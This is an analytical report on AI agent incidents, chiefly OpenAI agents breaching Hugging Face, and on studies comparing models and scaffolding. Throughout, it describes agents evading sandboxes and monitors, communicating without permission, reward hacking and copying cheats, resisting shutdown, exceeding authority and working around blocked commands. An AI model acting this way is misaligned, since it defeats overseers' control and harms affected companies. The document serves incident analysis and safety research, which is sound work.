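Some engineers and security specialists see the incident mainly as a failure of the setup. Haldar makes the clearest argument for this in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calling it a systems problem more than an alignment problem (whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends). He points out that OpenAI had deliberately given the agents permissive instructions and scaffolding to measure their full abilities. He argues that ordinary monitoring of network traffic could have revealed the attack, and that agents should never be able to write to the records of their own actions. He would examine the scaffolding before considering alignment.

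OpenAI's own account supports much of this. One of its teams noticed the message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, more than a month before the attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI uses monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this estimate may be generous because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies treat agents like insiders with privileged access and decide in advance when unexpected behaviour counts as an incident.

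This explanation accounts well for how far the agents got and why nobody stopped them sooner. It also explains the timing, since the impossible tasks and long runs gave many agents a reason to look for another way to pass. But it does not explain why agents that knew the attack was out of scope carried on. This differs from PocketOS, where the agent's token allowed the deletion. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart and offline, and the agents worked to get around those restrictions, so "the permissions were too broad" is a poor description of what went wrong.

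OpenAI had already tried repairing only the setup. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. OpenAI blocked the weakness it had found, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. METR's timeline shows agents communicating without permission again within about 20 hours of the first new runs. The people who approved the restart had reason to think they had fixed a security problem, because those leading the response did not know how significant the message board was. Their explanation was correct, but it left out the agents' tendency to look for a way around whatever blocked them.

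A more thorough repair might have kept the agents contained. Haldar's recommendations would be worth following even with a well-behaved model, because a model can be mistaken or an attacker can take control of it. His proposal to investigate the scaffolding first is more doubtful, because an investigator who starts there will find faults and may then see no need to examine the model.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the opposite view and objects that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". He is right that better sandboxes do not explain the agents' choices, but a bad tendency in the model does not explain why the attack arose from the unsolved tasks or why the warning in May had no effect. His objection is also slightly unfair, because OpenAI's two reports discuss misaligned training at some length.

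### Is the fault in the agent another symptom?

A supporter of the new view can accept that the agents behaved badly and still call that behavior a symptom. Developers are part of the blunt end because they choose the training and its rewards, so a bad disposition (a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way) is another case of "trouble deeper inside the system." Singhal similarly traces a model's failures to the people who shaped it.

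OpenAI's investigation of the research model's training is good evidence for this reply. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test, copied the original and received a high reward. In another, a social media post had to show a particular time, but the agent's tools couldn't set it. The agent took control of its machine to change the time, and the training rewarded that too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. So did the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents, which OpenAI thinks began as a side effect of training them to work in teams.

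On this account, the agents did in July what training had rewarded in the spring. In response, OpenAI is adding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But the evidence is partly circumstantial. OpenAI found these patterns in hindsight, knowing about the attack, and it says only that the rewards "may have contributed". Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training data and found no single root cause, so other dispositions may be harder to trace.

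The reply is probably true, but it gives up the new view's premise that those at the sharp end are doing their best, and it counts the agent's own goals as part of "the system". Nobody would accept a similar account that blamed a nurse's negligence on her upbringing. Such an account makes more sense for a model because a developer can change how it trains the next version. But if every fault in an agent counts as a symptom of the system, then the system is to blame by definition, and no evidence could show that the agent was at fault.

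A symptom can also cause further harm. Contaminated medicine is a symptom of trouble at the factory, but repairing the factory does not make the contaminated bottles safe, so somebody has to recall them. OpenAI did something similar when it stopped using the research model, locked away its weights (the numbers that training produces) and halted work on models derived from it.

#### A tendency that travels

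A nurse with a dangerous habit brings it to only one ward at a time, but a model's disposition is present wherever the model runs, so fixing one setup does not fix the others. The practical question is how far a tendency seen in one setting carries over to others.

Mythos 5 gives some evidence that such tendencies do carry over. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the model had internet access by accident in Anthropic's test and by design in AISI's. It took unauthorised actions in both, so the accident cannot explain the whole pattern. But both tests were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how the model behaves when sorting a customer's files.

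Anthropic later found another case, which an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Three months later the PocketOS agent, which also ran on Opus 4.6, used a credential nobody had given it for its task. The versions and tasks were different, so the incidents may have had different causes. Still, a PocketOS investigator who considered only Railway's tokens and Crane's files would have no reason to look for the earlier case.

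OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. That combination may well be rare, but the tendencies behind it are more common. METR (2026) had already reported that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. According to The Decoder, METR has also collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied their users, escaped from tests or fabricated results. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents because nobody knows how many runs they came from.

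On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model, with different later-stage training, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. This could mean that several models shared the disposition. It could equally mean that almost any capable agent would have used the leftover material, which would favour the engineering explanation. Comparing the models in a clean environment would help to decide between these explanations.

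The setup can also restrain a bad disposition. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and scaffolding used in its ordinary products. Developers who build an agent on the same model without those instructions and scaffolding may lose that protection, and they would have no warning if the published explanation of the incident had mentioned only a weak sandbox.

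Successful containment can make the fault harder to see. If a better sandbox blocks an agent's attempt to reach another company, nobody is harmed and there may be no incident to investigate, though the agent behaved exactly as before. After its own incident, AISI (2026) strengthened its test environments to prevent harm however a model behaved, and also investigated why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. OpenAI now has its monitors alert staff when a model takes a misaligned or dangerous action, which could reveal some failed attempts before a model finds a setup where they succeed.

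## Did the model or the setup make the difference, and which should be repaired?

Experiments can help determine whether an agent failed because of its model or its setup. An investigator changes the setup while keeping the model, then does the reverse, and counts the failures each time. People who investigate human accidents can rarely do this. Chapanis came close when he compared copilots on aircraft with different controls, but he could not have sent one copilot through the same landing a thousand times, because the copilot would have learned from the first few. An agent can start every run with no memory of the others, so an investigator can repeat the same test many times.

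### An invented example

Suppose a company uses an agent to delete unused files. It tries two models, A and B, each with a narrow credential that opens one folder and then with a broad one that opens all the company's storage. The figures are invented and give the number of runs in 1,000 that destroy something the company needed.

| | Narrow credential | Broad credential |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 20 |
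| Model B | 1 | 2 |

The company currently uses model A with the broad credential, and 20 runs in 1,000 fail. Narrowing the credential would prevent 19 of those failures, or 95 percent. Switching to model B would prevent 18, or 90 percent. These percentages add up to 185 because most of the failures needed both a careless model and a credential that let it reach important files, so either change would prevent them. The percentages therefore can't be read as shares of the blame.

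The credit for each repair also depends on which comes first. If the company narrows the credential and then switches models, the credential change is credited with preventing 19 failures and the new model with none. In the opposite order, the new model is credited with 18 and the credential change with 1. Averaging the two orders gives the credential change 10 and the new model 9, but this is a convention for sharing credit, and no test could show it to be right or wrong. There is therefore no single answer to how much of the fault was the model's, although there is one to how many failures would remain if the company changed only the model.

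A company that starts from a different cell of the table will learn something different. If it already uses model B, narrowing the credential prevents only one failure in 1,000 runs, and its managers may decide that narrow credentials aren't worth the trouble. If it has always used narrow credentials, the two models look equally safe until somebody issues a broad one. Safety tests in a tight sandbox can hide differences between models in the same way.

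The comparison also depends on where each run begins. If an investigator of the PocketOS deletion started every run with the token already found, the comparison would miss that some models might never have looked for one. Runs meant to compare models should start at the beginning of the task, even though rare failures then take many more runs to observe.

### Two models, with and without a safeguard

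OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that varied both the model and the setup. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra tasks in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales systems. The tasks were deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Both models were tested with and without a confirmation policy, a standing instruction about when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

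OpenAI also compared the two models on its separate computer-use benchmark, with and without automated review, in which a second model checks proposed actions. The figures come from the developer blog Tenten and match OpenAI's statement that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than Sol.

| Rate of unwanted outcomes, in percent | Sol | Sol with safeguard | Astra | Astra with safeguard |
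|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace tasks, overall (confirmation policy) | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| – unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| – disclosure of data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| – destructive actions | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Computer-use benchmark (automated review) | 22.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

In the workplace tasks, the confirmation policy alone removes 57 percent of Sol's unwanted outcomes, and switching to Astra alone removes 82 percent. On the computer-use benchmark, the figures are 80 and 89 percent. Either change alone removes all destructive actions. Someone who tested only the policy could therefore report, with good data, that Sol deleted things because nobody had told it when to ask, while someone who tested only Astra could use equally good data to report that Sol was a careless model.

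The confirmation policy depends on the model as well as the setup, because it works only if the model obeys it, and OpenAI trained Astra to follow such policies. OpenAI also wrote the tests and sells the models. Because it chose difficult tasks, the rates do not measure how often ordinary users would see these outcomes.

A simulation of OpenAI's own coding work comes closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, cut each conversation off partway, and had each model write the next turn in its normal scaffolding while another model imitated the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 73 of Sol's turns (about 1 in 740) and 34 of Astra's (about 1 in 1,600). Astra said more often than Sol that it might be in a test, but the gap in flagged misbehaviour remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had said so.

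The monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials, which matters for cases like PocketOS. A company that switched to Astra because of its better overall rate could therefore still need to keep tokens out of its files.

### The same model in different scaffolding

OpenAI's comparisons changed an instruction or added a reviewer. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the scaffolding, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and suggests looking at a forum, and the agent posts the user's private code there under the user's name. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, three kinds of scaffolding and two levels of reasoning. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs.

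Average violation rates ranged from 15.4 to 23.7 percent across the four models, but only from 18.1 to 19.7 percent across the three kinds of scaffolding. By these averages, the choice of model matters much more. But scaffolding affected individual models in ways that partly cancel out in the averages. Sol overstepped in about 14 percent of runs in two kinds of scaffolding and in 18.9 percent in Anthropic's. A developer who moved Sol from either of the first two to Anthropic's could see about a third more violations without changing the model.

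Zhang and colleagues deliberately left every forbidden action technically possible, so their result can't show what restricting permissions would do. It is relevant to O'Reilly's suggestion that reduced reasoning might explain the PocketOS deletion. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1 percent of runs against 19.3), though the effect varied between configurations and the researchers did not test Opus 4.6.

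### The same permissions, a different menu

Changing part of the setup can change what an agent does, even when its permissions stay fixed. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) assigned two copies of a model one software release each to complete on shared machines. Each agent could technically cancel or restart the other's work, but its written assignment covered only its own.

In the competitive version, an agent's reward was 50 plus half the difference between its score and its rival's. An agent stuck on 0 against a rival on 100 would earn nothing. If it restarted the rival's release, the rival's score would also fall to 0, and the agent's reward would rise to 50. Kanchi varied whether the reward was competitive, whether the menu of suggested actions listed this kind of interference, and whether the prompt stated what it would achieve. The tool for interfering was available throughout.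 Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in the following number of runs out of 52:

| | Not on the menu | On the menu | On the menu, with its effect stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reward | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Competitive reward | 0 | 20 | 52 |

Two other models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, followed the same pattern less completely, with 18 and 48 runs in the last cell. All of these acts required the broad permissions, but the cells with no interference had them too, so they cannot explain the difference. An incident report that recorded "excessive permissions" would be accurate but would omit what had changed.

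Changing the model also worked. In a second environment, where agents handled security incidents, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 9 of 10 runs when the menu stated the effect. The newer Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had 10 runs each and never interfered. With so few runs, a model with a true rate as high as 26 percent could plausibly produce that result. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of having detected that it was in a test.

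The newer models mostly explained their refusals by saying that interference would hurt the other agent or be unfair. Only about 28 percent of the explanations mentioned whose work it was. Refusing on grounds of harm is a weaker protection than it looks, because a model that holds back only when it foresees harm might well have sent the same command as the PocketOS agent, which by its own account expected its deletion to affect only staging.

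### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents are part of the setup too, as the message board in the Hugging Face attack showed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied their influence in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

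Seven percent of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Ninety-four percent of agents cheated after seeing a cheating submission that had been accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

Some teams cheated before there was any cheat to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that worked without it and with an empty record. The sentence described how the code would be checked but did not permit cheating.

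The model mattered as well as the setup. When shown an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 still reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs. As with the deletions in OpenAI's tests, replacing either the model or the record would have prevented the cheating. This does not show that one company's models are generally more honest, because in another study Vaid cites, by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

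Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later problems, though mostly within the same conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen one, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Starting afresh removed most of the added cheating, but more than a third of the agents still cheated. An investigator who saw one agent cheat on several tasks in a row might attribute all of it to a lasting disposition, when part of it came from what the agent had seen earlier in the conversation.

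#### How much clearer instructions can change

Apparent resistance to shutdown raised the same question in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with a shutdown in 84 percent of runs when told to allow it, and in all 1,000 runs when told that allowing it took priority over its task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade Research's tests of 13 models. The clarity of the instruction mattered there too, but some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

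AISI found a similar effect of wording in Astra, according to OpenAI's system card. In simulated hacking exercises whose rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Changing the instructions alone cut the rate by about 97 percent, but a missing rule cannot explain the two remaining runs.

### Comparing the repairs

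A company can use this kind of comparison to learn which changes would have worked. It still has to consider what each change costs, how many deployments it reaches, and what happens if the agent looks for a way around it.

| Repair | Main cost | Reach | Likely side effect | If the agent looks for a way around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Somebody has to work out what each task needs | One deployment | Legitimate work stalls when the limits are wrong | Holds unless a broader credential is within reach |
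| Delayed deletion | Storage | Every customer of the provider | Data that should go at once stays longer | Holds unless the agent can cancel the delay |
| Confirmation steps | Users' time and attention | Every user of the product | People approve out of habit | Fails if the agent can use an unguarded command |
| Better tool feedback | Engineering work on each tool | Every user of the tool | More text for the agent to overlook | Does little if the agent knows the limit and carries on |
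| Retraining | High, and only the developer can do it | Every deployment of the new version | Other behaviour changes too | Can reduce how often the agent looks |

#### Narrow credentials

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) isolates the effect of a credential unusually well. Five small models read documents containing malicious instructions, such as an order to delete a file they were supposed to summarise. Hagverdiyev recorded the action each model chose, then sent the same request to the server under a broad credential and under three narrow ones. With the broad credential, 8.9 to 37.8 percent of decisions led to harm, depending on the model. With the narrow ones, none did, and the server didn't refuse any legitimate requests.

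The zero is less impressive than it seems because Hagverdiyev knew exactly what each task required when writing the narrow credentials. The experiment shows most clearly how little a narrow credential changes the agent. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks and made every one of those choices before the server checked any credential.

Kanchi doubts that companies can tailor permissions to each task, since assignments may change every hour and no organisation reissues its access rules for every ticket. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) nevertheless recommends access that is narrow, temporary and revocable. Kanchi's own remedy suggests that much of this is possible where assignments are written down and kept up to date. A simple program checked each action against a list of who was responsible for what, and refused anything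 outside the agent's own work. In the security environment, it reduced Sonnet 4.5's interference from 27 of 40 runs to none and the rival's missed deadlines from 15 to none.

An agent with a correct credential can still do harm. A few of Kanchi's agents exaggerated the severity of their own incident to move ahead in the queue, and the program allowed it because the incident was theirs. Under a different safeguard, where a second model judged each action, one such exaggeration made the rival miss its deadline.

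#### Delayed deletion and confirmation

A delay like the one Railway added protects stored data, but it cannot undo sending an email, making a payment or leaking a file. For those actions, a person's approval beforehand may be the only protection.

There is some evidence that asking the user helps. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't. Agents may have asked more often when they were already being careful, so forcing every agent to ask might help less than these figures suggest. The survey of vulnerabilities advises that a request for approval should describe the action's effect, such as who will receive an email and with which attachment, instead of just asking "continue?" The same advice applies to PocketOS, where the command identified the volume only by a string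 of characters.

A confirmation step is more dependable when the server holds the command until a person replies than when it relies on the agent to wait. In AISI's exercises, Astra asked the user for permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

#### Better feedback from tools

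Feedback corrects ignorance, but how much it helps depends on the model. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying of the accepted cheat fell from 86 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1 but only from 95 to 81 percent for Luna. Warnings from honest agents worked better in some conditions. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Rejecting the cheat was much less effective. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

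More information can make an agent less safe. When Kanchi's prompt accurately told agents what interference would achieve, Sonnet 4.5 went from interfering in 20 runs to interfering in all 52. A tool message about the harm an action would do may restrain an agent, but one about the advantage may encourage it to act, so designers should test such messages before relying on them.

#### Retraining

Retraining affects the most companies. Suppose 1,000 companies each run model A 1,000 times with a broad credential, as in the invented example, and have 20,000 failures in total. One company that narrows its credential prevents 19 of them, while a developer that replaces A with B everywhere prevents 18,000.

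The results for Sol and Astra show that a developer can substantially reduce overstepping, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the reduction to a particular change in training. A new model can also be harder to investigate. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If Astra does delete something, its chain of thought may be less useful for finding out why.

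#### Safeguards that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can cause accidents. In his account, the parts of some systems interact in ways nobody foresees and too quickly for people to intervene. Each added safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. One of his cases is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966 after a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

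Of the repairs discussed here, Perrow's argument applies most strongly to a second model that judges the agent's actions. Kanchi's judge added 10 to 30 calls per run, with a median of 0.82 seconds each. In a small demonstration, it also blocked an action that would have helped the other agent, because the action named that agent's incident. A hospital or a power company could not treat such a refusal as harmless. A narrow credential adds less complexity because it mostly removes options. Perrow's argument is therefore a reason to prefer simple safeguards, but it does not show that complicated ones do more harm than good. OpenAI's automated review prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unintended outcomes.

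### When the agent treats a block as an obstacle

An agent may keep trying after a safeguard blocks one command. OpenAI tested this by starting runs just after something had blocked the model. In one test, an automated reviewer had refused an action and told the model not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and Astra never did. In another test, the environment had blocked the model, for example with an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

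The difference between 5 and 64 percent for the same model suggests that the wording of a refusal matters. The reviewer explained that similar attempts were also forbidden, while a bare error can look like a technical fault to work around. The tests differ in other ways, and the second covers mostly low-stakes situations, but clearer error messages would be easy to try.

The same repair to the setup can prevent fewer failures when the agent is more persistent. In the invented example, narrowing model A's credential prevents 19 failures in 1,000 runs if the agent gives up when blocked. If it looks for a way around the block in a share *s* of those cases, and a share *f* of its searches succeed, then 19 × *s* × *f* failures return. Suppose half of all searches succeed. With Sol's 64 percent as *s*, about 6 failures return, for a total of 7. With Astra's 19 percent, about 2 return, for a total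 of 3.

Astra can still do harm despite its lower rate. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, a user asked it to add fake users to a staging system for testing. When Astra was denied access through the normal route, it opened an administrative connection and wrote the fake users directly into the database. In another task, it rewrote a deployment script that allowed releases only from reviewed code. In both cases, Astra was carrying out the user's request and treated a safeguard as an obstacle.

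Blocked attempts are also easy to leave out of the statistics. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested older models in a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit per transfer. In one group of runs, the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and Llama 3.1 attempted them 82 percent of the time. Counting only completed transfers would have shown no violations. A company that restricts an agent's credential should therefore record what the agent tries to do afterwards.

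### Which repair should come first

Immediately after an incident, the company should narrow the credential's permissions and make sure that somebody can undo the next deletion. Neither repair requires a diagnosis, and both are useful even if the model turns out to be at fault. The company should keep a copy of the old setup, since an investigator will need it for the comparison. If the agent has already evaded other blocks, narrowing one credential is not enough, and the company should stop using the agent or isolate it until somebody has removed the other routes.

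An agent should ask for confirmation before taking actions that nobody can undo and that are rare enough for people to read each request, such as large payments or messages to customers. An agent that deletes thousands of temporary files a day needs a delay instead, because no one would read that many requests properly.

Improving feedback should come first when correcting the agent's mistaken belief would change what it does, as it probably would have in the September deletion. If the agent already has the correct information and carries on, as Mythos 5 did in most replays, more feedback probably won't be enough.

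Retraining should come first when the same behaviour appears in several setups, or when the agent repeatedly works around limits it has acknowledged. Only the developer can retrain the model, but a customer can switch to another one in the meantime. A developer should be slower to retrain over a failure that disappears in a fresh session, because starting each task with a clean record is a simpler repair. In Vaid's experiments, that would have only partly fixed the problem, since many of the agents that started fresh still cheated. Even when the model is clearly at fault, a new version may take months, and until then the old one will keep whatever access its users have given it.
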